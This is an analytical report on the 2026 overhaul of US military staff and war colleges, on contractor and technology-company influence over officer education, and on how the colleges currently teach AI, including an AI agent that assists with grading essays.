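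The November order extended the policy on tenure to the staff and war colleges. New civilian teachers will not get emeritus status either, and where the colleges use three-year contracts, they will judge performance on teaching and national security research, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (2026). Hegseth made all 33 directives effective immediately, as Fletcher reported, but the colleges have longer to carry many of them out. Parry gives deadlines of between 90 and 270 days:

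- By 7 February 2027, the services must report their first changes to courses and institutions.
- By 8 May, the colleges must have developed their standard wargames and examinations and created the Warfighter Chairs for officers fresh from command.
- By 6 August, the last deadlines will have passed.
- During the 2027–28 academic year, the colleges will introduce the new assessments and grading rules, along with more teaching on AI and the other listed subjects.

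The under secretary will review progress with senior military leaders at least every 60 days, so a college will find it harder to satisfy this order with one lecture. Spending on deterrence lessons never got that kind of review. But the published accounts don't specify the hours for AI instruction or what officers should be able to do with AI.

The standard assessments may matter more than any subject on the list. Under the old system, seminar teachers graded their own students, which the Department considers subjective. With a common wargame or examination, some of that power moves to whoever writes the test, because students and teachers will concentrate on what it covers. If the game's designers include an AI system that sometimes gives bad advice, every student will have to deal with it, but if they leave AI out, it will probably be the first subject to lose teaching time.

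Hegseth announced the order in a speech at the Naval War College, and most news reports covered only part of it. The fullest account is *Hegseth's War on Thinking* (Resistance Kitty, 2026), from an anonymous newsletter that is openly hostile to him but worked from a transcript. According to this account, Hegseth said that long theoretical theses would no longer be the main test of achievement at the war colleges, and that he wanted oral examinations and a permanent system of wargames between the colleges. He also said that civilian accreditors would not dictate the colleges' standards or curriculum, that he would change the colleges' boards of visitors, and that he had ended the Naval War College's agreement with Brown University in October. The newsletter adds that he didn't read out all 33 directives and that the speech alone doesn't establish that the colleges will give up accreditation.

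Hegseth has also intervened in promotions, which Rosen would consider more important than the timetable. In June he ordered the services to give more weight to joint warfighting ability. Gordon (2026), writing in Stars and Stripes, found it unclear how Hegseth's new "data-driven" measure would work, since each service has its own system for evaluating and promoting people. NPR's *Leaning into culture war flashpoints, Hegseth says he has transformed U.S. military* (2026) reported that he had also intervened in promotion boards and effectively ended some senior officers' careers, which drew criticism from both parties. Nothing in these reports suggests that officers will be rewarded for understanding AI, though promotion boards might count skill at questioning an AI system as warfighting ability.

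### Have the schools drifted?

Hegseth argues that "academic drift" led the colleges to put theory and ideological concerns ahead of preparing officers to fight. He proposes to judge every school by one question: "Does this program forge leaders who will win America's wars?" The Department of War's *Task Force to Ensure Senior Service Colleges Focus on Building Warfighters* makes the same complaint more bluntly, contrasting warfighters with "social justice warriors".

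People close to the schools had already made a milder version of this argument. In *The Urgency of Warfighting Renewal*, Marcell, McAlpine and colleagues (2025) complained that courses were losing focus because outsiders kept adding requirements, such as climate security and diversity. Hegseth, by contrast, puts much of the blame on professors and civilian universities. If Marcell and colleagues are right, replacing teachers will free very little time, and new requirements in Hegseth's order will take up some of it.

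It is also hard to tell how far the schools had drifted, because nobody has published how many hours they spent on these topics. The complaint is old. Wadle and Venable recall that in 1981 the Army journal *Parameters* reprinted an essay by the historian Michael Howard because people were arguing about how the Army's schools taught military history. More recently, the Joint Chiefs made preparation for war the guiding idea of their reforms, and three services did the same in education strategies they published in 2023. Official strategies don't prove that classes followed them, but they suggest that people had tried to correct the problem before 2026.

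Critics of the order think it addresses the wrong weakness. Owens argues that American officers already plan and fight campaigns well, and that the country's failures have come from not connecting military success to political aims. Pollock (2026), in *The military needs strategic thinkers, not just operators*, likewise thinks officers need to learn how to deter wars and turn military power into lasting political advantage. This is a reasonable argument for keeping strategy in the course, but a weaker defence of the colleges' record, because they have taught strategy for decades and the failures happened anyway. Owens answers that civilian leaders set the aims of a war and can ignore officers' advice. He may well be right, but then the outcomes of wars are weak evidence of whether the colleges are any good.

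Owens agrees with Hegseth on some points. He thinks accreditation encouraged the colleges to value diversity over scholarship and military experience, and he does not want "wokeness" there. But he wants to keep the civilian faculty. In his experience, they brought regional and historical knowledge that their military colleagues could not match, and they stayed at the colleges, while officers expected to return to their units.

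The Warfighter Chairs would bring in recent experience that long-serving professors often lack. A colonel just back from a command may have used AI tools that nobody on the faculty has seen. But recent experience can also mislead, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Educating for Joint Warfighting* points out. The generals who led Europe's armies in 1914 had decades of experience in colonial wars, and almost none of it helped them. The senior American commanders of the Second World War had seen little or no combat, but they had studied hard.

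For technical subjects, the most serious objection to three-year contracts is probably the loss of expertise. Nuclear strategy and operations research owed much to civilians. The contracts have one advantage in AI, where a specialist's knowledge can go out of date quickly. But companies want the same specialists and can pay them more, and job security was one of the few things a college could offer to compete.

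Academic freedom also matters for practical reasons. Resistance Kitty worries that pressure to understand the administration's strategy could become pressure to endorse it. Students once mocked the lecturer who told them that atomic wargames ended in stalemate, but they needed to know this. A teacher whose contract is soon up for renewal might leave that lecture out.

### What the new Congress could change

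The Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, so Hegseth can expect a less friendly Congress from January 2027. It could hold hearings, demand the task force's findings and ask for the records on Brown and the cancelled fellowships. It could also write protections for civilian teachers into law, or add AI to the subjects that every joint course must cover. The strongest precedent is the 2021 law that protected the cyber college. The colleges also have an ally in Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Reed represents Rhode Island, home of the Naval War College, and has called many of Hegseth's actions reckless.

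The timing favours the Pentagon. Congress usually passes its annual defence act in December, and by December 2027 all the order's deadlines will have passed and students will be several months into the new courses. Congress could act sooner through a spending bill, but President Trump could veto either bill.

Hegseth may not stay in office. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, is pursuing eight articles of impeachment against him, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supports the effort. The articles concern military operations and war powers, not education, and removing him would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A new secretary could withdraw the November order with a single memorandum, since no law requires most of it. The fellowships would be fairly easy to restart, but rebuilding a faculty takes longer, as the cyber college found after Congress saved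 it.

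## How far do contractors and technology companies shape the teaching?

A college that has lost expert teachers can partly make up for the loss with people, money or software from companies. The companies have their own reasons to help, since a student who gets used to a product at staff college may later help decide what the service buys. The danger is capture, where a public body's choices serve the interests of an outside group it depends on instead of its own purpose.

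An outside organization can influence what a school teaches without having captured it. RAND, for example, shaped the teaching of nuclear strategy partly because its analysts had good arguments. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that a school chose something worse for its students and better for a company, and that it would not have done so without the company's influence. Colleges seldom publish their reasons for choosing a lesson, so direct proof is rare. Five questions can help a critic decide where to look.

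- Did the company write the material? The author of a first draft decides what to leave out, and reviewers notice mistakes more easily than omissions.
- Does the course teach one product or the underlying skill? An officer who has learned the menus of one planning program has to start again when the service replaces it. An officer who can trace a recommendation back to its data can do that with any program.
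- Does the course teach failures? A company has little reason to bring up cases in which its product misled someone or a cheaper method worked as well.
- Who pays the instructor? This includes anyone the instructor hopes will pay him next year.
- Could the school teach the subject if the company left? If not, it will find it hard to refuse what the company wants.

One bad answer is only weak evidence of a problem, since a company's engineer may well write the best available lesson on how a system works. But a school with bad answers to most of these questions would probably not notice if its teaching had come to serve a company's interests.

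### A contractor's manual on contractors

In the clearest case of a company writing doctrine, the Army's Training and Doctrine Command hired Military Professional Resources Inc. (MPRI), a private military company, to write the manual on using contractors in war. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, MPRI's main author, Michael Williams, started with "some basic guidelines" from the Army but otherwise had "a clean slate". The Army reviewed the draft, sent back revisions and published the manual under its own name as *Contractors on the Battlefield* (2003). MPRI also won two contracts in Iraq, together worth $2.6 million.

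The manual left out a ban that limited the industry's business. In December 2000 Patrick Henry, an assistant secretary of the Army, had barred contractors from most intelligence work, partly because the Army has less control over a contractor than over a soldier. In his memorandum, Henry named this manual and asked for changes to reflect the ban. The new edition included details as minor as the shoes contract employees should bring, but it didn't mention intelligence work. Reporters later found contractors doing sensitive intelligence work in Iraq.

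Williams said he knew there had been "some memo or some comment" but that MPRI received no definite instructions about it. He thought the limits belonged in a companion manual, which MPRI had also written, in 1999, before the memorandum existed. A spokesman for the command said that, as far as he knew, memoranda weren't Army policy, although Henry's memorandum stated that it was. A company with an interest in the subject wrote the doctrine, and the omission suited companies like it, but nothing shows that MPRI left the ban out on purpose. The Army had issued the memorandum, reviewed the draft and published it without the ban, so poor supervision explains the omission at least as well.

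Congress later decided that officers needed to know more about contractors. A law for the 2008 fiscal year required the Pentagon to include contractors in exercises and to train people outside its purchasing offices to manage contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Training the Military to Manage Contractors During Expeditionary Operations*.

### Retired generals with two employers

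Senior mentors are retired generals, admirals and senior officials who advise serving officers during wargames, exercises and courses. In 2009 a USA TODAY investigation, republished by ABC News as *How Some Retired Military Officers Became Well-Paid Consultants*, identified 158 of them. About 80% had financial ties to defence contractors, and 29 were full-time executives at such companies. The services paid mentors roughly $200 to $340 an hour. Because mentors worked as contractors, not employees, they didn't have to follow government ethics rules or name their other clients. Some taught at war colleges. The Army was using mentors in 70 exercises a year, up from 31 in 2002.

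The arrangement could help a company in two ways. A mentor might learn about a service's future needs, which a rival company would not know. Retired General Gary Luck, who helped run the mentor programme at Joint Forces Command, said he told colleagues they were paid twice, "monetarily and informationally". A mentor might also steer the officers he advised towards his company's products. Retired Admiral Robert Natter, for example, advised on a Marine exercise about operating from bases at sea while he sat on the board of the weapons maker BAE Systems. Two years earlier, a BAE executive had described a gun the company was developing for ships used in such operations. Natter said he knew of no such product and that mentors seldom discussed specific systems. There is no evidence that his advice favoured the gun.

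General James Mattis, who led Joint Forces Command, doubted that anyone could refute the first concern. He argued that the only alternative was to have "amateurs" either on company boards or teaching officers. Admiral Henry Chiles, a former head of Strategic Command who mentored at the National Defense University, disagreed and kept away from defence companies because he thought mentoring required it.

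In April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the services to hire mentors as government employees instead of through contracts. The Department of Defense's *Senior Mentors Policy* capped their pay at $179,700 a year, required them to report their finances, and barred them from working on matters in which they had a conflict of interest or passing inside information to an employer. Better-paid mentors who served 60 days or more also had to wait a year before representing clients to the Pentagon. That November the Defense Acquisition Regulations System (2010) banned contracts for mentors' services.

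Most mentors left the program. The Pentagon's inspector general (IG) counted 355 mentors in 2010 and examined the 194 who worked for the Navy, the Marines and three joint commands. Moore (2011) reported in *IG* that only 11 of the 194 had become government employees by February 2011, and that seven of those soon resigned. *98 Percent of Former Military Officers Drop Out of Pentagon Program*, by the watchdog group POGO, adds that the seven left before they had to file their financial reports. Officials said that mentors disliked the disclosure, the pay cap and the limits on their private work. These rules all took effect together, so nobody can tell how many mentors would have stayed if the Pentagon had required only disclosure.

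It was also unclear how many mentors the Navy had. The Navy told USA TODAY that it was paying four in 2009, but the inspector general counted 109 in 2010. The two counts may use different definitions, but the Navy could hardly have checked its mentors for conflicts of interest without a reliable list of them.

The programme later recovered, but it stayed smaller than before. *Pentagon Mentor Program for Retired Generals and Admirals Under Criticism*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, reported about 80 mentors, paid roughly $90 an hour, of whom only a few worked for defence contractors. That rate is close to the original pay cap, which comes to about $86 an hour over a full working year. The Pentagon found dozens of experienced people who would accept the new terms, which weakens Mattis's argument about amateurs. But these figures don't show whether the mentoring got better or worse.

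### Chairs, foundations and placements

Private foundations raise money for several of the colleges. The Marine Corps University Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that federal rules restrict what public money can pay for and that the university's needs exceed its budget. Some of the money the foundations raise affects teaching directly. The Marine Corps University Foundation's *MCUF Welcomes Trent Hone as the Marshall Chair of Strategic Studies* describes Hone as helping with both teaching and curriculum development. He has worked as a consultant, but he also wrote a respected history of how the US Navy learned to fight, a subject in which no company has an obvious interest.

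A chair named after a company deserves more scrutiny. The U.S. Naval War College's *US Naval War College establishes Leidos Chair of Future Warfare Studies* announced a post funded through the college's foundation by Leidos, a large defence and technology contractor. The holder was to identify capabilities the Navy needs, assess "potential systems", and lead an institute whose research informs the Navy's decisions about future weapons. Leidos might want to sell some of those systems. However, the college gave the chair to Sam Tangredi, a retired Navy captain already on its faculty, and nothing suggests his assessments favoured the donor.

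Lockheed Martin has a closer connection with the National Defense University's Eisenhower School, which teaches senior officers about defence industry and resources. The university's *Faculty* page lists Peter Ahern, a retired Marine officer and Lockheed's director for Navy and Marine Corps programmes, as "Private Sector Chair-Lockheed Martin". A school that teaches about industry has good reason to want someone from industry, and students can see from his title who employs him. Someone else should still teach them about Lockheed's cost overruns.

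Unrestricted gifts create a weaker link because the donor doesn't choose how the college spends them. The Army War College partly funds its Chair of War Studies with such gifts, according to the Army War College Foundation's *Chair of War Studies*, though the post is currently vacant.

The known scandals over gifts involved money rather than teaching. In 2012 the Navy dismissed the president and provost of the Naval Postgraduate School after investigators found, among other things, that they had improperly accepted gifts from the school's foundation (MPR News, *Navy fires grad school president, citing mismanagement*, 2012). The Navy's under secretary said the investigation cast no doubt on the quality of the teaching or research, according to the local radio station KAZU. He had an interest in reassuring people, but the published findings support him.

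Since the 1990s the Pentagon has also sent a few selected officers to spend most of a year at a company instead of at war college, under a programme later called Secretary of Defense Executive Fellows. Hosts have included Google and SpaceX. Officers can learn a lot there about how a technology company makes decisions, and can also become friendly with a future supplier. The programme's influence on teaching is indirect, because most fellows return to ordinary posts and not to the faculty.

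### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising another AI company. They formed Detachment 201, a group of part-time advisers. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would help with "talent management", including how to recruit and train technical people.

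The executives' companies had a large financial interest in military work. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com article, reported that Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI development and that OpenAI won a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides interviewed for the article strongly supported bringing technical experts into uniform, but almost all criticised how the Army had done it. The Army responded at the time that the four executives would not make purchasing decisions.

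A year later the Army described much stricter rules. When it commissioned three more executives in June 2026, a spokesman said members must withdraw from any matter affecting their financial interests, file confidential financial reports, and have lawyers review each task, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). The Army may have tightened the rules after the criticism, or explained them badly the first time. Outsiders can't check how well the rules work because the financial reports are confidential.

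Recusal also works better for contracts than for general advice. An executive can easily stay out of a decision about his own company's software, but less easily out of a discussion about whether the Army needs more autonomous weapons, since the answer could help his company and many others. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first cohort of executives with influencing strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones, as well as work on munitions supplies.

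None of the published accounts of the executives' work mentions a syllabus, a manual or a staff college lesson. Their most relevant work may be on personnel, since the Army's chief technology officer said Sankar had been "very helpful on talent management". If Stephen Rosen is right that officers follow the incentives of the promotion system, advice about whom to recruit and reward could eventually matter more than a lesson. For now, though, the executives' influence on officer education is only suspected. The Navy plans to commission executives too, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026).

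### GenAI.mil

Far more officers learn about AI through the tools they use at work than in any war college course. On 9 December 2025 the War Department launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models for unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025). Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using it immediately and wrote that AI "should be your teammate" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). More than three million people are eligible, and more than two million used it in a single week in September 2026 (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Product training is therefore probably the first formal AI teaching that many officers receive.

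Google helps provide this training. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026), a Google vice-president, writes that the company runs regular training sessions and office hours with the Pentagon's AI office. It makes sense for Google to explain its own product, but in its launch announcement the department said the training was meant to "build confidence". It also claimed that connecting Gemini to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable". Search can give a model better sources, but the model can still misread them or choose bad ones. An officer who leaves the training more confident but no better at checking outputs may become more prone to automation bias.

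The table applies the five questions to GenAI.mil's training and to the two best-documented older cases.

| Question | Manual on contractors | Senior mentors before 2010 | GenAI.mil training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the material? | MPRI, with Army revisions | Unclear, and much of the advice was spoken | Unclear, but Google runs some sessions |
| Product or skill? | Neither, but it concerned the author's industry | Mostly skill | Separate training for each product |
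| Are failures taught? | It admitted that supervision was "convoluted" but omitted the intelligence ban | Unknown | Unknown, but the stated aim is confidence |
| Who pays the instructor? | The Army paid MPRI, which also sold services in war zones | The services, and usually defence companies too | Google, at least for its own staff |
| Could teaching continue without the company? | Yes, if the Army assigned its own writers | Yes, with other retired officers | General lessons could, product lessons could not |

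GenAI.mil's training does poorly on the question about products and may not do well on the one about failures. That is acceptable for an hour of training on how to use a program. It would be a serious weakness if a staff college counted that hour as its teaching on AI judgment, meaning a commander's ability to decide when to use an AI system, how far to trust it and when to overrule it.

### Who describes the classes?

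Companies also influence what the public hears about military AI teaching. *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College*, an article on Military.com, reports that the Marine Corps War College is testing AI for intelligence support, developing possible plans and prediction in wargames, with instructors supervising every output. The two interviewees are the chief executive of Ethos, which sells AI training tools, and a retired admiral on the board of Atombeam Technologies. The article quotes nobody who teaches or studies at the college.

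The only measured result comes from Ethos. Its chief executive, Andrew Powell, said one customer in the Department of the Navy had halved its course failure rate after modernising its training with AI, saving more than $2 million in a year. The claim may be true, but Powell doesn't name the course or give the number of students, and failure rates also fall when a test gets easier or the students are stronger. The customer may not have been the war college. Powell also recommended that schools find a commercial partner with a record of government work, a description that fits Ethos.

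The admiral, Chris Becker, gave more useful advice. He warned about false conclusions and said that learning how far to trust AI was as important as having it. Someone from a company can therefore raise the right issue, but readers would learn more from an instructor who could say how often the tools misled students and whether the students noticed.

### What schools can't do alone

Companies have a good answer to much of this criticism. Staff colleges don't build advanced AI models, and few of their teachers have worked with people who do. The models also change within months, while a college may take a year or more to approve a course. A school that excluded the companies could be teaching about systems its students no longer used. Leavenworth's instructors had a similar problem with atomic data in 1949.

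This is a strong case for giving schools access to models and to the engineers who know their faults, but a weaker one for letting a company decide what officers learn about the models. Google's engineers know how Gemini works, but a brigade staff can better judge whether a plan would leave a bridge undefended. A college can invite an engineer for one class and have its own instructor design the exercise. The Navy drew on civilian scientists in much this way when it set up its operations research course.

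Relying on one company also carries a practical risk, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows. The department had planned to add Anthropic's model, Claude, to GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August a federal judge ruled this illegal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A college that had built its exercises around Claude would have had to rebuild them for reasons unrelated to teaching.

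### Comparing the safeguards

Disclosure has the best evidence behind it. After 2010 the share of mentors with industry ties fell from about four in five to a few out of 80, although the Pentagon combined disclosure with a pay cap and limits on outside work. Disclosure also takes little effort. Dan Guttman, an expert on government contracting, thought the public was entitled to know about MPRI's part in the contractors manual and the company's other interests, and a sentence on the title page could have disclosed both. But disclosure only alerts readers to possible bias. They would still have needed to know about Henry's memorandum to notice that the ban was missing.

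Using several suppliers protects a school if one of them leaves. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok to GenAI.mil, and an official told Vincent that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. Having three models also allows a good exercise, in which teachers give each model the same problem and ask students why the answers differ. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learned from much of the same material and may share a mistake. All three suppliers also benefit when the military uses more AI, so adding a third does little to produce a lesson on when not to use it.

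If the government owns the course material, a school can keep teaching when a contract ends and can rewrite a lesson without asking permission. In December 2026, an official who runs a Defense Department training academy said the department was developing its own AI training, which would be "very basic" but compulsory (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). That should at least give everyone a starting point that no supplier controls. However, owning the material does not guarantee that it will be revised. The Army owned the contractors manual and could have changed it at any time.

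Independent faculty are probably the most important safeguard, because the others depend on someone who can spot what a company has left out. They are also the most expensive, and Hegseth's overhaul may make them harder to keep. A teacher on a three-year contract who expects to look for work in industry has a reason to soften criticism of possible employers. There is little direct evidence of this, because nobody has compared what tenured and short-contract teachers say about suppliers.

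Classes on procurement failures would cost little and would suit officers who may later write requirements, though the companies involved would be unlikely to offer to teach them. The schools have examples of their own. The DoD Inspector General's *U.S. Naval Academy Officials Did Not Adhere to Contracting and Gift Policies* (2011) found that the academy had wasted about $3.5 million on a contract for a short film and television commercials, and had improperly accepted $343,208 in corporate money. Students could work out who asked for the film, who approved it and which warning signs they missed, then apply the same questions to an AI contract. No published study shows that officers who take such classes become better buyers.

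## What are officers being taught about AI now?

American staff and war colleges began adding practical AI lessons in 2025, mostly as short modules and electives. Most of these lessons are about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which respond to written requests called prompts.

Officers are taught three subjects, in very unequal amounts. One is how to use AI tools, for instance to draft a supply plan quickly. Another is how models work and fail, which would help an officer understand why that draft might send trucks over a bridge that doesn't exist. The last is how to command a force that relies on AI. Even a general who never writes a prompt has to decide which staff work to give to a model, how much time the staff needs to check it, and how they will manage if the enemy jams the network.

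Official American documents now often call AI "super intelligence", or SI, though in the schools the term refers to the same tools as before. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) traces the change to President Trump, who had adopted the term by late September. The Navy made it compulsory in October (Simkins, *A 'super' rebrand*, 2026), and on 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people at almost everything. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the official usage more aspirational than accurate.

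### Fort Leavenworth

The School of Advanced Military Studies, which gives selected majors an extra year at Leavenworth, ran its first AI module in late July 2025. Yandura (2025), in *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education*, describes three lessons over three days, totalling ten and a half hours of class time, on AI theory and ethics, practice with tools such as CamoGPT and Ask Sage, and leading organisations that use AI. Six students from the outgoing class designed the module with two faculty mentors, and the faculty adopted it almost unchanged. Student designers know what their successors will find useful, but they may leave out topics that none of them has studied.

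Several officers said the module changed their minds about AI. An armour officer who started out sceptical was thinking differently by the end of the first day, and a British intelligence officer came to see AI as an "imperative". These accounts suggest the module made officers keener on AI, but nobody has reported testing whether it also made them better at catching AI's mistakes.

On 12 November 2025, 32 students at the staff college played a one-day wargame with an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that a team of students and instructors built the agent in just over a week at no cost, using software the Army already had. They loaded it with joint doctrine and handbooks on the enemy. Before the game, the students had two hours of instruction on using AI, writing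 prompts and overriding the output. In each turn, they entered their plan, got back about a page and a half on how the enemy might react and what could follow, then reviewed this and asked for changes. A turn took about 20 minutes, so the students played nine in a day, compared with about two in the usual game with dice.

Nine turns let students see many more consequences of a decision, but they learn more only if the game's results are realistic. Players of a dice game can read and dispute the table that settles each battle, while a model's reasons are harder to trace. If the agent overrated enemy air defences, the students practised against that error nine times instead of twice. The college could easily check for such errors by having experienced umpires judge some of the same turns without seeing the AI's answers.

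Two of the instructors behind the wargame, Anthony Joyce and Timothy Williams, then created a 48-hour elective called AI Basics. Students learn how developers build and train models, and then each builds an agent for their next unit. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) reports that 130 students, including chaplains and medical officers, completed the course in the spring of 2026, and that nearly two thirds of the students had little or no experience of using AI in operations. A Zambian lieutenant colonel built a system to help soldiers understand doctrine, and an American major built one to analyse the information that small civil affairs teams collect.

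The 48-hour elective is slightly longer than the basic nuclear weapons block that McGarr planned for 1958–59, but every student had to take McGarr's block. The college plans to move some of the first AI lessons into the core curriculum. Joyce expects nearly three times as many students to leave with AI skills next year. Their new units will have to maintain the agents they bring. Officers move on every few years, so a unit could end up relying on an agent whose only expert has left.

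### The Army and Naval War Colleges

Army War College faculty taught a two-day course called AI 201 to soldiers and civilian staff of the Pennsylvania National Guard on 11 and 12 February 2026. *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026) describes seven skill areas, including task delegation. Students break a task into parts and decide which parts AI can handle, which a person should do, and where AI should come in, if at all. For a report on whether a battalion is ready to deploy, a model might summarise the maintenance records, while an officer decides whether the shortages matter. Kelly Ihme, who taught the course, said almost nobody else was teaching this material. It is closer to what a commander needs than most lessons on writing prompts, and it would also suit the colonels who study at the war college.

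The Naval War College gave incoming students a day of talks and workshops on 30 July 2026, including sessions on cybersecurity and law. The next day it held a conference for teachers, which began as a small gathering and grew to 265 registrations, some from other military schools (Koenig 2026, *U.S. Naval War College students and faculty discuss uses*). Sessions covered preparing class discussions, designing courses and using AI in wargames. The college's president, Rear Admiral Darryl Walker, said AI could provide "crystal clear battlespace awareness". Students should learn to question that claim, because a model can sort reports quickly, but the reports won't include a submarine that nobody has detected.

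The college has put particular effort into wargaming. On 29 and 30 September it hosted what U.S. Naval War College (2026) calls the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming, which uses games for research. Two of the college's students, Majors Jones and Sanko, built an AI tool that helps commanders explore possible moves and countermoves, according to the U.S. Naval War College.

### Marine Corps University

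Marine Corps University has worked on AI since 2018, longer than most of its counterparts. Tracy and Jensen trace this work to Project Athena, which recorded how people played in wargame tournaments so that software could learn to propose plans. The university then worked with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate plans, keep the best and vary them. The researchers tested the algorithms with a computer simulation of a military campaign. When language models became available, students at the School of Advanced Warfighting, a planning course for selected officers, worked with the Pentagon's AI office to explore how the models could help planners.

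The university lets each school experiment in its own way. *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*, by Major Jessica Aich, gives the best account of what happened in a classroom. Aich teaches at the Expeditionary Warfare School, a 41-week course for up to 250 officers, mostly captains. In early summer 2025 the school planned a single 90-minute lecture on AI. In August its director decided that students should be planning with AI tools by the following February. No teacher had deep technical expertise, and the school had no money for the project.

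The school therefore offered an elective in which students taught themselves to build tools, while the faculty judged whether the results made sense as military planning. The tools could use only unclassified data and had to work with a free account. Twenty-three students, about a tenth of the class, volunteered. Thirteen finished, each spending between 10 and 80 hours of their own time, and they produced ten usable tools. One cut the time to draw command-and-control diagrams from hours to 20 or 30 minutes, so planners could offer the commander several arrangements instead of one. Others calculated supplies or compared munitions for a target. The class used the tools in its main amphibious planning exercise.

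Aich found that the students who already planned well got the most from AI. They spotted invented facts, weak assumptions and departures from doctrine in its output. Weaker planners often missed such errors because the output looked polished and plausible. Aich helped lead the elective and doesn't count the errors, so this is an informed impression. But it is more believable than the praise in most official accounts because it is unflattering to part of her own class.

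AI is only one part of the university's reform, which concerns joint warfare. Tracy and Jensen want majors to leave the staff college able to run a joint task force in combat, and lieutenant colonels to leave the war college able to coordinate several. They think this requires classified material on real weapons and plans, and compare studying modern war without it to training surgeons who may not cut into cadavers. The university has begun offering classified seminars at the major bases for its distance students. Tracy and Jensen don't want to exclude foreign officers, but those officers would presumably miss some of the classified instruction.

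Teachers also have to keep up with current military practice. A historian writing about the American Civil War campaign of 1864, for example, should also attend a current course for commanders of land forces, and other instructors join exercises and joint staffs. Tracy and Jensen don't mention retraining teachers in AI, although Aich's school had no AI expert.

Tracy and Jensen call the results preliminary. They say that students were better than earlier classes at explaining how military actions serve a campaign's objectives, and that some took part in a trial of how well they could write a commander's estimate, a short assessment of the options, under time pressure. They also want to hear from the graduates' commanding officers. Few schools have collected that kind of evidence about any of the subjects they added after 1945. But these measures concern joint warfare, so better marks on them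 wouldn't show that officers had learned to judge AI.

The next step in teaching AI is classes on how models work and which problems they can and can't solve. In May 2026 the Marine Corps also ordered all Marines to complete a 45-minute online course in basic AI by the end of the year. Selected Marines and members of other services were due to play wargames against an AI-controlled enemy, in a tournament that Harper (2026) describes in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*. The games involve drone swarms and carrier groups, and players can use a language model to review their performance afterwards.

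### Where the hours go

| Course | Students | Time | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Advanced Military Studies module | One class of majors | 10.5 hours | All three subjects, briefly |
| Leavenworth wargame | 32 | 2 hours of instruction and a one-day game | Using a tool |
| Leavenworth AI Basics elective | 130 | 48 hours | How models work, then building agents |
| Expeditionary Warfare School elective | 13 finished | 10 to 80 hours of their own time | Building tools |
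| Army War College AI 201 | National Guard soldiers and civilians | 2 days | When to use a tool |
| Naval War College workshops | Incoming students | 1 day | Talks, including law and cybersecurity |

The Leavenworth elective comes to about 6,240 student-hours (students multiplied by hours), the Marine elective to between 130 and 1,040, and the instruction before the wargame to 64. On these figures, most of the time goes to volunteers learning how models work and building things with them. Very little goes to teaching officers to command a force that relies on AI. The clearest example is the part of the School of Advanced Military Studies module that covered leading such organisations. That part lasted three and a half hours if the module's three lessons were equally long and one covered only this topic.

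There are practical reasons for this. A student who has built an agent has something to show for the course, and the teacher can see whether it runs. Command is harder to teach because officers haven't yet agreed on how to do it. Joyce writes in *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that no doctrine exists for using AI agents to inform decisions and that the Army is learning as it goes.

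### An AI that grades essays

Joyce's article is mainly about Athena, an AI agent that helps the staff college's instructors with grading. It is unrelated to the Marines' Project Athena. In a blind test, Athena graded fifty exams that instructors had already marked. Its grade was within five percentage points of the instructor's on 42 of them (84%), and the average gap was 2.6 points. Joyce calls this a powerful validation of Athena's consistency.

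The result is hard to interpret because Joyce doesn't report how widely the instructors' grades varied. If the grades followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 points (an invented figure), a program that ignored the essays and gave every one the average grade would come within five points of the instructor's grade about 85% of the time. A better test would check whether Athena ranks the essays in the same order as the instructors and agrees with them as closely as two instructors agree with each other.

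Athena was more clearly useful in showing that some of the college's exam questions conflicted with the rubrics for marking them. Students had already complained about confusing instructions, and the faculty rewrote them for the next year.

Joyce's team also had Athena imitate fifty instructors, ten each of five types, including strict graders, lenient graders and experts on doctrine. A copy running on another company's model imitated fifty more. Joyce thinks the disagreements are the most valuable part. If 95 of the simulated graders give a B and five give an A or a C, the instructor should find out why. This is a good habit, but the hundred opinions aren't independent, because they come from only two models. Most of the spread may come from how Athena's builders told it to be strict or lenient.

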